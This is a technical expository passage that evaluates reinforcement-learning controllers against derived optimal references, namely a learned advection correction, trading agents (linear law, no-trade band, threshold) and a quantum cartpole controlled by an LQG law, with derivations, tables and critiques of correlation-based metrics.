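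The size of a correction matters a lot in practice. *On numerical broadening of particle-size spectra* (Olesik, Banaśkiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reviews a family of schemes called MPDATA, which follow an upwind step with corrective steps that counteract its diffusion. It cites a 1988 finding that strengthening the counteracting velocities by just 4 to 8% let one corrective pass replace several, halving the computing time without much loss of accuracy. An error of a factor of 2.6 is far outside that range.

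### When the speed varies

Because the speed varies from place to place in the study's flows, the two formulas differ in shape as well as size. The correct formula weights the second derivative by $c(1-c)$, which is greatest at $c = 0.5$ and decreases in faster flow, whereas the printed formula weights it by $c(1+c)$, which keeps increasing.

The effect on the correlation depends on the range of speeds. The study's coarse time step is 0.9 cell widths, so $c$ is 0.9 times the local speed. In its new flows, the single vortices, the largest speed along either axis lies between 0.5 and 1. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that $c$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 over the grid and that the second derivative is unrelated to the speed and averages zero. The correlation between the two formulas is then

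$$\frac{\overline{c^2(1-c^2)}}{\sqrt{\overline{c^2(1-c)^2}\;\;\overline{c^2(1+c)^2}}} \approx 0.83,$$

where the bars mean averages over the grid. If $c$ only reaches 0.45, it is 0.98. A flawless network could therefore miss a perfect score by a noticeable margin because of a sign in the reference. It is tempting to connect the 0.83 with the measured 0.82, but the real flows are two-dimensional and their speeds are not evenly spread, so the match is probably a coincidence.

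### The sign of the whole correction

The sign of $\Delta t\,\epsilon^{n-1}$ also needs to be resolved, because it is minus in the table of correlations and plus in the derivation. The February 2025 revision by von Bassewitz and colleagues has the same signs in both places.

A positive correlation with the negative of the optimal action would mean that the network corrects in the wrong direction. At the top of a wave, where the scheme has lowered the concentration, the network would lower it further. In the sine example, this leaves 15% of the amplitude after 50 steps, compared with 38% without correction. But the trained network reduces the error, so the mistake must be in the formulas or the table.

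A different definition of the truncation error, together with a misprint, could explain both sign problems. Many texts define the error as what remains when the exact solution is put into the scheme, which is the opposite of the definition in the derivation. Under that convention the optimal action is $-\Delta t\,\epsilon^{n-1}$, the time term in the printed formula has the correct sign, and only the two space terms would be misprinted. But this is a guess from the printed formulas, and the correlations may well come from a correct calculation. The study's public code repository, cselab's *Closure-RL*, lists a notebook called action_interpretation.ipynb among those that reproduce the results. The notebook can be used to check which signs went into the correlations.

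### What the reward pays for

Even with every sign corrected, the reference is not the action that the reward favours most. Let $e$ be the current error at a grid point, the coarse value minus the fine one. The reward for an action $A$ at that point is

$$R = e^2 - (e-A)^2 = 2eA - A^2,$$

which is largest at $A = e$. As in the follow-up study, the best action for the immediate reward removes the whole accumulated error. The reference removes only what the last step added, and the two coincide only if all earlier corrections were perfect.

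Over many steps, the reward favors leaving some of the error uncorrected. If each step adds 0.01 and the policy always clears the whole error, it receives a reward of 0.0001 per step. A policy that leaves a standing error of 0.04 and removes only the new 0.01 each time receives $0.05^2 - 0.04^2 = 0.0009$ per step, nine times as much, while keeping the simulation permanently wrong. The discount factor of 0.95 does not remove this incentive, because the extra reward arrives at every step. Training limited it by ending a run once the average error passed 1.5%. The network would also have trouble holding the error at a chosen level, because it receives no direct measurement of it.

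The network may well have learned to remove some old error along with the new. A network trained on handwritten digits could learn how sharp a pen stroke normally is and restore a stroke that has been blurring for several steps. This would barely affect the correlation. After ten uncorrected steps the sine wave has lost 17% of its amplitude, and the correction for the whole loss has nearly the same shape as the correction for the last 1.9%. The effect would be visible in the slope, because such a network would make corrections several times larger than the reference.

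### The ceiling for a policy with partial information

Because the network receives only the coarse field, there is a limit on how well its actions can correlate with the true error. Let $O$ be the patch of concentration and velocity on which the action depends. Given $O$, the expected immediate reward is

$$2A\,\mathbb{E}[e \mid O] - A^2,$$

and the best action is $m = \mathbb{E}[e \mid O]$, the average error over all the situations that would produce the same patch. If a patch goes with an error of 0.01 half the time and 0.03 the other half, the best action is 0.02, which is never exactly right.

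The remainder $e - m$ is uncorrelated with anything computed from $O$, including $m$ itself. So the covariance of $m$ and $e$ equals the variance of $m$, and

$$\mathrm{corr}(m,e) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(m)\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(e)}}.$$

The best action's correlation with the true error is the square root of the share of the error's variance that the patch accounts for. No other function of the patch has a higher correlation with the error. If the patch accounts for half the variance, the highest possible correlation is 0.71.

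Squaring the reported correlations gives shared variances of 49% for 0.70 and 67% for 0.82. A network could do no better if its input accounted for only that share of the variance in the true error, but it could do much better if its input accounted for nearly all of it. The regression line helps to distinguish these cases. For the best action under partial information, the slope of the action on the true error is $\mathrm{Var}(m)/\mathrm{Var}(e)$, the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.82 should come with a slope of about 0.67. A very different slope would mean that something other than missing information was affecting the actions.

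The study compares the actions with an estimate of the error rather than the error itself, so this ceiling does not apply directly to the published numbers. The estimate consists of second derivatives of the coarse field, and the network has most of the information needed to compute them. Von Bassewitz and colleagues argue in their appendix that local information should generally be enough to correct a numerical scheme. If so, missing information explains little of the gap between 0.82 and 1.

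A likelier culprit is the estimate. It uses the curvature of the field at the previous step, but by the time the network acts, the flow has carried the dye a fraction of a cell further, and the error has moved with it. For a single sine wave at $c = 0.45$, one can work out how well the estimate, with its signs corrected, correlates with the exact one-step error:

| Length of one wave | Correlation of the estimate with the exact error |
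|---|---|
| 16 cells | 0.98 |
| 8 cells | 0.93 |
| 4 cells | 0.73 |

A network that removed the one-step error exactly would get these scores against the estimate. The drop from 0.82 on digits to 0.70 on clothing could therefore come from finer detail in the clothing images, which makes the estimate less accurate, rather than from the network handling clothing badly. Sampling the study's own fine simulation on the coarse grid can settle this, because it gives the exact one-step error, as a manufactured solution does.

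### How many data points there are

Each sample has 4,096 grid points, but neighbouring points are far from independent, so a correlation of 0.7 is less certain than the number of points suggests. A pen stroke is several cells wide, so the curvature at one point largely predicts the curvature at the next. The network's actions at adjacent points are even less independent, because their patches share 32 of 33 columns.

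For a rough idea of the effect, consider two rows of 64 values in which each value has a correlation of 0.9 with its neighbour. A standard approximation puts their worth at about

$$64 \times \frac{1-0.9^2}{1+0.9^2} \approx 7$$

independent pairs. The empty background of a digit adds little, because the action and the reference should both be near zero there. Most of the correlation comes from the edges of the strokes.

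The whole sample is the sensible unit of analysis, and von Bassewitz and colleagues report their results this way, with a mean and standard deviation over 100 samples. If those samples come from separate simulations, the averages are uncertain by less than 0.01, and the difference between digits and clothing is real. Chance does not plausibly explain correlations this high and consistent. Dependence between points would matter more in a test of a single picture, or of a small residual pattern within it. Because the domain wraps around, a simple way to run that test is to shift the reference sideways by random distances and recompute the correlation each time. This preserves the smoothness of both fields and breaks only their alignment.

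### Would a sharpening filter score as well?

Image editors have a sharpening filter that subtracts a fixed multiple of the second derivative at every point. The filter doesn't use velocity or model advection. The network may have learned something like this filter rather than the truncation error, since its architecture comes from image restoration and it was trained on images of digits.

In the rough estimate above, with $c$ spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, a plain sharpening filter has a correlation of 0.94 with the right correction and 0.82 with the printed formula. So a high correlation is weak evidence that the network uses the velocity at all. The nearly identical scores on old and new flows are also weaker evidence than they seem, because changing the flow would have little effect on a filter that ignored the velocity. The two-dimensional numbers would differ, but the study reports no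 rival reference to judge 0.82 against.

Computing the filter's correlation on the same 100 samples would be a start. It would be better still to intervene. The network is a function that anyone can evaluate on any input, and cselab provides the trained weights. One could hold the concentration fixed, supply a uniform flow along one axis, and vary its speed. The three candidates predict quite different strengths of correction, given here as multiples of $\Delta x^2\psi_{xx}$:

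| $c$ | Right correction | Printed formula | Sharpening filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | constant |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.055 | constant |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | constant |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.855 | constant |

If the strength peaked near $c = 0.5$, the pattern would be hard to explain except as a correction for this particular scheme. If the network kept sharpening in still water, it would be acting at least partly as an image filter. Training always included at least one vortex, so a perfectly uniform flow is somewhat unlike the training flows, and it would be wise to repeat the test with a weak vortex added.

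### Residuals, and running the formula

The slope and intercept should be reported with a map of the residuals, because each possible cause of the unexplained third of the variance would produce a different pattern. Neglected higher-order terms would leave residuals along the sharpest edges. A reference that lags behind the dye would leave paired residuals of opposite sign on the two sides of a stroke. If the time term had the wrong sign, the residuals would grow with the speed of the flow. If the network removes old error as well as new, the residuals should resemble the reference and grow as the run goes on.

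Finally, one can run the derived correction in place of the network. The leading term of the truncation error depends only on the coarse field and the velocity, so a real run can compute it. Corrections of this kind work well on top of upwind steps, as in MPDATA. Olesik and colleagues used MPDATA to simulate the growth of cloud droplets, where numerical diffusion makes the range of droplet sizes too wide. In a simulated column of air, a single corrective pass roughly halved the relative spread of sizes at the heights with the most liquid water. In a simpler test with a known solution, the best variants reduced the artificial broadening by up to a factor of ten but required more computation.

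The benchmark for the coarse advection run is the network's average error of 1.46% after 50 steps on digits in familiar flows. The printed formula would probably do badly, as it does on the sine wave, and the version with the corrected sign should do much better. If the corrected version matched the network's accuracy, the part of the network's actions that the formula doesn't explain would contribute little to accuracy. If the network were still more accurate, that part would contain something useful that the leading-order formula lacks, and a lower correlation with the formula would not be a flaw in the network.

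## Trading agents tested against known optimal strategies

Some trading problems allow a stricter test than the coarse simulation did, because a person can solve their optimality equations. In 2020, Chaouki and colleagues at the investment firm Capital Fund Management trained networks on three problems with a known optimal or nearly optimal strategy. This was an early systematic test of its kind. They noted that earlier studies of learned trading had mostly compared agents with strategies that were not themselves optimal.

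### A signal, a position and a cost

The agent trades a single asset. At each step it observes a signal $p_t$, which forecasts the next return, and its current position $h_t$, the number of units it holds (negative if it has sold units it doesn't own). Its action is the trade $a_t$, so the new position is $h_{t+1} = h_t + a_t$. The signal fades according to

$$p_{t+1} = \rho\,p_t + \text{noise},$$

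with a persistence $\rho$ of 0.9, so that about half of a signal is gone after seven steps. Its variance is 1.

The reward is the expected gain $h_{t+1}p_t$, minus a cost for trading and a penalty for risk. The agent has to plan ahead because a position bought today will cost something to sell when the signal fades. Without the trading cost, it could choose the best position at each step independently.

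Chaouki and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks together. One outputs the trade, and the other, the critic, estimates the total future reward of a trade in a given state. DDPG adjusts the first network to raise the critic's estimate.

The agents were trained in two settings. In the easier one, the reward contained the signal. In the harder one, it contained the actual return, which is the signal plus noise with a standard deviation up to ten times as large. The noise averages to zero, so the same action is optimal in both settings.

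### Deriving the linear law

In the first problem both the cost and the risk penalty are quadratic. The agent maximises the long-run average of

$$h_{t+1}\,p_t - \Gamma a_t^2 - \lambda h_{t+1}^2,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the price of trading and $\lambda$ the weight on risk. Consider holding slightly more after today's trade and trading slightly less tomorrow, so that all later positions stay the same. At the optimum this change must gain nothing:

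$$p_t - 2\Gamma a_t + 2\Gamma\,\mathbb{E}[a_{t+1}] - 2\lambda h_{t+1} = 0.$$

The extra unit earns the signal, makes today's trade dearer, saves part of tomorrow's trade and adds risk.

Since everything in this condition is linear, it is natural to try a linear law, $a_t = -k h_t + g p_t$. The expected trade tomorrow is then $-k h_{t+1} + g\rho p_t$. Substituting this and collecting the terms in $h_t$ gives

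$$k^2 = \frac{\lambda}{\Gamma}(1-k),$$

and collecting the terms in $p_t$ gives

$$g = \frac{1}{2\,[\Gamma(1 + k - \rho) + \lambda]}.$$

Chaouki and colleagues set $\Gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, for which the optimal trade is

$$a_t^* \approx -0.418\,h_t + 0.611\,p_t.$$

At each step, the agent should close about 42% of the distance to a target position of $1.46\,p_t$. If trading were free, it would move immediately to $p_t/2\lambda$, or $1.67\,p_t$. The target is smaller because the signal will fade before the agent has finished trading on it. The coefficient on $p_t$ in the optimal trade is 0.611, and it would be 0.291 if the signal had no persistence.

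The paper gives two expressions for the 0.418 that should be equal, but in the first, $4/x^2$ is misprinted as $4/x$, which would give 0.515.

### A band and a threshold

In the second problem the cost is proportional to the size of the trade, $\Gamma|a_t|$, as when a trader pays a fixed spread per unit. The risk penalty stays quadratic. Near the cost-free target $p_t/2\lambda$, moving a little closer gains almost nothing, but each unit traded still costs the full $\Gamma$. So the agent should do nothing while its position is within a band around the target. When the position is outside the band, the agent should trade only to the nearest edge.

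The exact edges are complicated, and Chaouki and colleagues approximated them with a band of constant half-width $b$, using grid search to find the value that earned the most. Jaisson (2022), in *Deep differentiable reinforcement learning and optimal trading*, solved a closely related problem by training a network directly on the known equations, and found that the true band is lopsided. An agent with a large long position should sell as soon as the target drops below what it holds, but need a much stronger signal to buy more. This makes sense for a signal likely to fade, because further purchases would soon have to be reversed. A learned policy that departs from the constant-width band may therefore be right.

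Jaisson also found that the no-trade band widens as the signal becomes more variable. A heuristic that replaces the future signal with its average makes the band too narrow and so trades too much. In a linear-quadratic problem, that replacement would be harmless because the optimal action does not depend on the noise.

The third problem keeps the proportional cost but replaces the risk penalty with a limit on the position, here 2 units long or short. The expected gain is now proportional to the position, so if it pays to buy one unit, it pays to buy up to the limit. The optimal policy buys to +2 when the signal exceeds a threshold $q$, sells to -2 when it falls below $-q$, and otherwise keeps its current position. Chaouki and colleagues again found $q$ by grid search. *On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs* (2025) considers a similar trader who is always either long or short,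 and computes the switching rule by value iteration, which applies Bellman's equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

### How close 16 agents came

Chaouki and colleagues trained 16 agents for each problem and setting, differing only in their random seeds, and tested them on ten new runs of 5,000 steps. The last column gives the smallest and largest average distance between an agent's positions and the reference positions.

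| Problem | Noise in reward | Reference reward | Best agent | Mean | Worst | Position difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear law | No | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.665 | 0.655 | 0.081–0.218 |
| Linear law | Yes | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.596 | 0.415 | 0.128–0.781 |
| Band | No | 0.254 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.234 | 0.063–0.126 |
| Band | Yes | 0.254 | 0.225 | 0.181 | 0.135 | 0.131–0.441 |
| Threshold | No | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.815 | 0.101–0.321 |
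| Threshold | Yes | 0.901 | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.803 | 0.143–0.346 |

Without noise, the mean agent earned 95 to 98% of the reference reward on all three problems. In the noiseless linear case, the mean difference in position was 0.14, or about 13% of the average position size under the linear law, which is about 1.07. With noise, the worst agent's positions were off by almost three quarters of that average.

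The measured rewards are somewhat uncertain. The linear law has an expected reward of 0.642 per step but scored 0.681 over the ten test runs. The gap of 0.004 between the best agent and the reference is therefore meaningful only if both were tested on the same random signals.

The noisy results for the threshold problem overstate the agents' performance because they include only agents whose training converged. Chaouki and colleagues report no median for this case, which implies that at least half of the 16 agents diverged. Even without noise, half of the agents diverged until the researchers added a smooth penalty for positions well beyond the limit. The penalty is below 0.001 at the limit, so it hardly changes which action is best, but it gives the algorithm a gradual slope to follow instead of an abrupt limit.

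Profit would have been a misleading substitute for the reward because it leaves out the risk penalty. An agent can raise its profit by taking larger positions than the objective justifies. One agent trained with noise on the quadratic problem made a profit of 1.674 per step, compared with 1.298 for the reference.

### Why actions can differ while rewards barely do

For the linear law, one can calculate exactly how much reward a wrong action costs. Let $V_t(s)$ be the best expected total reward from state $s$ at step $t$ onwards. The loss from taking action $a$ is

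$$L_t(s,a) = V_t(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + V_{t+1}(s')\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. The loss is zero for the optimal action and positive for any other. In a linear-quadratic problem every term is quadratic in the action, and a quadratic with its minimum of zero at $a^*$ has to be

$$L_t(s,a) = w_t\,(a - a^*)^2.$$

Now let the learned policy run and add up the losses. Each $V_{t+1}$ subtracted at one step reappears with a plus sign at the next, so all of them cancel except the first, which is the total that the optimal policy would earn. What remains is

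$$J^* - J = \mathbb{E}\sum_t w_t\,(a_t - a_t^*)^2,$$

where $J^*$ and $J$ are the expected total rewards of the optimal and the learned policy. The average is over the states that the learned policy visits, because those are the states in which the losses occurred.

The weight for the trading problem follows from the law itself. Already holding one more unit saves the cost of buying it, so the slope of $V$ with respect to the position is $2\Gamma a^*$, and $V$ contains the term $-\Gamma k h^2$. Adding the curvature of the cost and of the risk penalty gives

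$$w = \Gamma + \lambda + \Gamma k \approx 1.718.$$

The mean agent without noise earned 0.016 less per step than the reference. According to the formula, its trades were typically off by $\sqrt{0.016/1.718}$, or about 0.10. A typical optimal trade is about 0.31, so an agent's trades can be off by nearly a third of that size while it loses just over 2% of the reward.

A policy that always makes 80% of the optimal trade loses only 1.2%, and one that makes half of it loses 9.7%. Chaouki and colleagues saw this flatness in their grid searches, where many different parameter values earned almost the same reward. They also observed agents come very close to the reference early in training, then become unstable and settle on slightly worse policies.

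The formula also explains why errors in rarely visited states do little harm. Under the linear law, the agent's position follows the signal closely. The agent holds a short position of more than one unit while the signal is above 1 in only about 3 of every 100,000 steps. On a map of position against signal, this corner is as large as any other, so a bad error there is conspicuous despite its small effect. Chaouki and colleagues also attribute the deviations at the far ends of their learned policies to how rarely those states are visited.

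Bergault, Bodor and Guéant (2025), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, trained a network to manage the inventory of a trading desk that has to accept whatever its clients buy and sell. With quadratic costs, the optimal trading speed has a closed-form formula, in which speed is proportional to the inventory and rises towards the end of the day. The network matched this formula well except at large inventories, which it had learned to avoid and so rarely encountered. A standard numerical solution was also inaccurate there, because it needs an artificial boundary. Without the formula, a disagreement between the network and the numerical solution at large inventories could have been due to an error in either.

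Flatness can also make the optimal action hard to learn. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained networks to act as a broker whose clients include a trader with private information. The broker's optimal trading speed is linear in the state, and they used the reward-gap formula above to measure how much reward each network lost. Without random orders from other clients, the simpler network had a root-mean-square error of 5.5 on a scale from -100 to 100 and lost little reward. With random orders, the error rose to 20.4, and the network's payoff was -7.06, compared with 0.13 for the reference.

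To find the cause, Wong and Campajola first trained the same type of network to copy the reference actions in the version without random orders. Its error was only 2.3, so the network was large enough to represent the law. They then tested whether the critic could rank two actions 20 units apart in the same state. Its rankings matched simulation in 51.7% of cases, barely better than chance, although it could distinguish good states from bad ones. They also changed the reward so that its average was exactly $-w_t(a_t - a_t^*)^2$, which directly rewards the network for matching the derived action. This did not reliably help, with a 95% interval for the change in payoff of -5.00 to 8.14. The new reward was about 75% more variable from step to step.

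In another test, the broker could not observe the informed trader's position or signal. A controller estimated both from past changes in inventory and used the estimates in the optimal law. It earned 0.1297, almost the same as with full information, while the networks lost more than 20. Since the controller used only what the broker could observe, missing information explains almost none of the networks' shortfall.

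### Why a straight line misdescribes a band or a threshold

Correlation and slope suit the linear law, but they miss important features of the other two policies. Suppose an agent holds nothing, its band has a half-width of 1, and its cost-free target takes values spread evenly from -3 to 3. It doesn't trade while the target is between -1 and 1, and beyond that it trades only the excess. The best-fitting line through these trades has a slope of 0.52 and a correlation of 0.95, although the policy's actual slope is 0 inside the band and 1 outside. An agent that had learned only this line would also have a correlation of 0.95 with the band policy, but it would trade and pay costs at almost every step.

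The threshold policy scores about the same. For a signal spread over the same range, a threshold of 1 and a position limit of 2, the fitted line has a slope of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.94. It predicts a trade of 0.89 at the threshold, where the policy jumps from 0 to 2. Adding the position to the regression does not solve the problem, because the position changes the shape of the response. An agent at +2 cannot buy, so it ignores every positive signal and sells 4 units when the signal drops below $-q$.

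Chaouki and colleagues plotted the trade against the signal separately for positions of -1, 0 and 1, and drew contour maps of the trade over position and signal. In the band problem, the plots have a flat stretch where the best agent does not trade, with roughly straight slopes on either side. This flat stretch is in nearly the same place as the reference's. In the threshold problem, the best agent makes large trades beyond the threshold and hardly any below it. A neural network can only approximate the jump at the threshold with a steep slope, and the same limitation affected Jaisson's network, which was trained on the known equations.

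A single average distance would miss these features. In the threshold problem, a mean position difference of 0.2 could come from an agent that always holds 1.8 units instead of 2, or from one that always holds 2 units but in the wrong direction 5% of the time.

Bergault and colleagues made similar plots for their trading desk under proportional costs. Their network learned a no-trade zone, but the zone's edges moved more over the day than those of the numerical solution. Outside the zone, the network brought the inventory back gradually instead of in one step. The numerical solution earned slightly more on average, and Bergault and colleagues suggest that a flat objective may explain why such different policies had similar rewards. In a version with both proportional and quadratic costs, the average rewards were within 0.5% of each other.

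Someone who has sold an option can hedge the risk by holding some of the underlying asset, in an amount called the delta, which changes with the price. When trading costs are proportional, a formula by Whalley and Wilmott gives a no-trade band around the delta. *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (Kumar, 2026) compared this band with three networks on Bitcoin options, over episodes of up to 24 hourly steps. The band policy traded 2.47 times per episode on average, while the networks traded about 20.4 times, as often as a hedger who ignores costs.

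The band policy and the networks both follow the delta, so their positions would probably correlate strongly. Only the number of trades shows that the networks lack a band. That number exaggerates the financial difference, because proportional costs depend on the total amount traded and many of the networks' trades were small. The networks' trading costs were 19 to 26% higher than the band policy's. They also did worse on the measure of extreme losses they were trained to reduce, so trading without a band was not an improvement, at least on the 16 days in the test.

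Kumar attributes the failure to limited training data and the lack of a built-in switch between trading and not trading. The absence of the current position from the listed inputs may be another cause. A band policy has to compare the target with what the trader already holds, which a network without memory cannot do from market data alone. Two of Kumar's networks had memory and could in principle have worked out their position, but they would have had to learn to do so.

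In *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging*, Arzel and Lehdili (2026) trained a plain network on simulated prices. Even with its previous position as an input, it traded more often than networks designed to output the two edges of a band. They plotted the learned edges against edges from a numerical solution of the optimality equations. The closest match came from a network that starts with the Whalley-Wilmott formula and learns only a correction to it. Some of that agreement existed before training, so it is weaker evidence of learning than the bands that Chaouki and colleagues' agents found from rewards alone.

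High correlations can also mislead if they are measured only on trades. Jaisson trained a network with two signals, one slow and one that lasts a single step. The network's trades had a correlation of 0.50 with the fast signal and 0.26 with the slow one, while its positions had a correlation of 0.17 with the fast signal and 0.88 with the slow one. Plots of the positions over time show that the slow signal determines the position the network aims for, and the fast one determines when it buys. The trade correlations alone might suggest that it mostly trades on the fast signal. DDPG, the algorithm that Chaouki and colleagues had used, obtained only 87% as much reward on this problem, and its learned policy lacked the symmetry between buying and selling that the problem requires.

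### The same reference in a different market

A standard reference for selling a large block of shares is the Almgren-Chriss schedule, which balances the cost of selling quickly against the risk of waiting. In continuous time, the number of shares left at time $t$ is

$$q_t = Q\,\frac{\sinh(\kappa(T-t))}{\sinh(\kappa T)},$$

where $Q$ is the initial number, $T$ the deadline, and $\kappa$ increases with the seller's aversion to risk and the volatility of the price, and decreases with the cost of fast trading. The schedule ignores price movements along the way. This is optimal if past prices contain no information about future ones.

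Garcin, Pu and Verrier (2026), in *Optimal execution in a fractional setting with reinforcement learning*, varied this assumption. Their simulated prices can trend, so that rises tend to follow rises, or reverse, so that falls tend to follow rises. They trained a separate network for each degree of trending or reversal and gave it a forecast based on past prices. When past prices were uninformative, the network recovered the Almgren-Chriss schedule. Otherwise, it outperformed the schedule, and by more when prices were more predictable. In those markets, matching the schedule perfectly would have meant failing to use the forecast.

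The trading cost used to derive the law also matters. Wong and Campajola halved the broker's trading cost but kept using the law derived for the old cost. It earned 0.296, while the law recalculated for the new cost earned 0.530. A network trained to correct the old law closed only 2.2% of this gap.

Other traders can also invalidate a reference. The Almgren-Chriss model treats the effect of an order on the price as fixed, but real dealers adapt to the orders they receive. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, simulated dealers that learn, and found that strategies optimised for a fixed price effect perform poorly against them. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) points out that when two sellers compete, the equilibrium schedule depends on whether the model bases each seller's temporary price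 effect on that seller's own orders or on both sellers' combined orders. A network trained under one convention and compared with the schedule for the other would seem to deviate even if it had learned the equilibrium for its own convention perfectly.

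## A quantum particle held in place by a learned controller

Wang, Ashida and Ueda (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Cartpoles*, trained networks to keep a simulated quantum particle on top of a potential hill, much as a standard reinforcement learning exercise balances a pole on a cart. For a quadratic hill, the reference is a linear control law derived from theory. Nobody knows the optimal action for a quartic hill, so changing the hill's shape can leave the controller without a valid reference, as a change in the market did in the trading problems.

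### Measuring and pushing

A quantum particle has no definite position. Its wave function determines the probability of finding it at each place, and on a hilltop this probability spreads out and slides down both sides at once. A uniform push moves the distribution but cannot narrow it. The simulation therefore includes a continuous, weak measurement of position, which keeps the distribution narrow but also disturbs the particle at random. No fixed sequence of pushes can correct for random disturbances, so the controller must react to the measurement results.

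The controller picks one of 21 evenly spaced forces, from a strong push left to a strong push right, and applies it for 1/36 of a period. A period is the time one oscillation would take if the hill were inverted into a bowl. A run ends when more than half of the probability lies outside fixed boundaries. Every step before that earns the same reward, so the network is trained to make runs last as long as possible. Without control, a run on the quadratic hill lasts about half a period.

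Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of observation. Some networks received moments of the distribution, such as average position, average momentum and the spreads. Others received the whole wave function, and a third group received the raw measurement outcomes together with the forces already applied. The researchers also trained networks to cool a particle in the corresponding bowl-shaped potentials, where the reward is minus the energy.

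### Why a linear law is the reference

On a quadratic hill the downhill force is proportional to position, so the average force depends only on the average position. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar p$ be the average position and momentum, $m$ the mass, $\kappa$ the steepness of the hill and $F$ the controller's force. Then

$$d\bar x = \frac{\bar p}{m}\,dt + \alpha\,dW, \qquad d\bar p = (\kappa\bar x + F)\,dt + \beta\,dW,$$

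where $dW$ is the random part of the measurement result. The distribution becomes Gaussian, and its spreads settle at values that the force cannot change, which makes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ constants. Two numbers are then enough to describe the state, and they obey linear equations with Gaussian noise.

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the standard solution for such systems. It first estimates the state from the noisy measurements, then applies a linear law to the estimate as if it were exact. Here the estimate consists of $\bar x$ and $\bar p$, which the program computes from the measurement record. The law minimises the accumulated value of

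$$\frac{\bar p^2}{2m} + \frac{\kappa\bar x^2}{2}.$$

Wang (2019), in *Quantum Control based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis that preceded the study, derives the law from a physical picture. The particle should move towards the top with just enough speed to stop there, which requires

$$\bar p = -\sqrt{m\kappa}\;\bar x.$$

Whenever noise knocks the particle off this line, the controller pushes it back. How hard it should push depends only on the distance from the line, $s = \bar p + \sqrt{m\kappa}\,\bar x$. With no force, $s$ grows at the rate $\omega = \sqrt{\kappa/m}$. The constant force that brings it to zero by the end of a step of length $\tau$ is

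$$F^* = -\frac{\omega s}{1 - e^{-\omega\tau}} \approx -6.2\,\omega s$$

for steps of 1/36 of a period. Wang and colleagues use a close approximation to this force, cap it at the strongest push and round it to one of the 21 values.

In the cooling task, the quadratic loss is the energy that the network is trained to reduce, so the LQG law is optimal apart from the cap and the time steps. In Wang's thesis, shortening the time steps to a quarter of their usual length reduced the average number of energy quanta left in the particle under this law from 0.327 to 0.274. The theoretical value for continuous, unlimited control is 0.257.

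The LQG law is derived for a cost based on squared distance, while the reward for balancing counts survival. The law is still a sensible choice here. Failures happen when $s$ grows too large, and since the noise is symmetric, the safest action at each step is to bring $s$ as close to zero as the cap allows, which is what the LQG law does. The match is not exact, because the rules define failure by position rather than by $s$.

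### Equal scores on the quadratic hill

The table gives balancing times in periods (higher is better) and the energy left after cooling (lower is better). This energy is measured as the number of energy quanta for the quadratic bowl, and as the energy above the lowest possible level for the quartic bowl.

| Controller | Balancing, quadratic | Cooling, quadratic | Balancing, quartic | Cooling, quartic |
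|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network given moments | 41.71 ± 0.32 | 0.329 | 13.84 ± 0.21 | 0.0057 |
| Network given wave function | 38.44 ± 0.30 | 0.330 | 12.89 ± 0.20 | 0.0065 |
| Network given raw measurements | 12.77 ± 0.20 | 0.372 | – | – |
| Linear law | 42.02 ± 0.33 | 0.331 | 13.45 ± 0.21 | 0.0140 |
| Semiclassical rule | – | – | 5.32 ± 0.08 | 0.0113 |
| Damping | – | – | 2.32 ± 0.03 | 0.0169 |

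On the quadratic hill, the balancing times of the network given moments and the linear law differ by 0.31 periods, less than the uncertainty of the difference. Their cooling scores are equally close. The network given the wave function balances the particle for a noticeably shorter time. Wang and colleagues suggest that this network has trouble computing averages such as $\bar x$ because they are quadratic in the wave function, while its layers mostly add and rescale their inputs.

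The network given raw measurements did much worse. It had to learn the estimation as well as the control. Missing information can hardly be the reason, because with the study's settings a measurement outcome loses more than 99.9% of its influence on the best estimate within one period, and the network received the measurements from the last two periods. In the thesis, an earlier network of this type never survived a full run of 50 periods. After Wang added 100 runs controlled by the linear law to its training data, it survived 7.2% of runs.

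Wang and colleagues compare the controllers' scores, not their actions. The network may therefore have learned the linear law, but a tie in survival time doesn't establish that it did. Actions that differ somewhat from the optimal one can earn nearly the same reward, as in the trading problems, and the test cannot reliably detect differences in survival time below about 2%.

### The force plots in the thesis

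Wang's thesis compares the actions of the linear law and a trained network by plotting the force for each as a surface over average position and momentum, with the spreads fixed at their usual values. In both the cooling and the balancing task, the two surfaces have the same overall shape, with a steep slope between two flat regions where the force is at its limit. Wang describes the learned control as "qualitatively the same" as the optimal one.

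The balancing plot also shows a difference on the steep part, where the particle spends most of its time. The network mainly uses four or five of its 21 forces there, so its surface looks like a staircase. Wang suspects the network learned to use these forces early in training and never properly learned to use the others.

The staircase would barely lower the correlation between the network's forces and the reference forces. If the reference forces were spread evenly over a range and a network rounded each one to the nearest of five evenly spaced levels, the correlation would still be 0.98. Counting how often the network uses each force would reveal the problem immediately, as counting trades revealed the missing no-trade band.

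The thesis network survived 85.4% of its 50-period runs, compared with 89.8% for the linear law. If failures arrive at a constant rate, as they roughly did in the later study, these percentages correspond to average survival times of about 320 and 460 periods. So a policy that looks qualitatively the same may still have an average survival time about a third shorter. Rounding the linear law to 21 forces gave 89.3%, so the limited choice of forces does not explain the gap. The staircase may explain it, but Wang did not test this, for example by restricting the linear law to the forces the network used most.

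Wang tested a version of the linear law that always pushes at full strength in the direction the law prescribes. It held the particle in place in only 71.0% of the runs, so pushing in the right direction is not enough. The network's better score is some evidence that it had also learned when to push gently.

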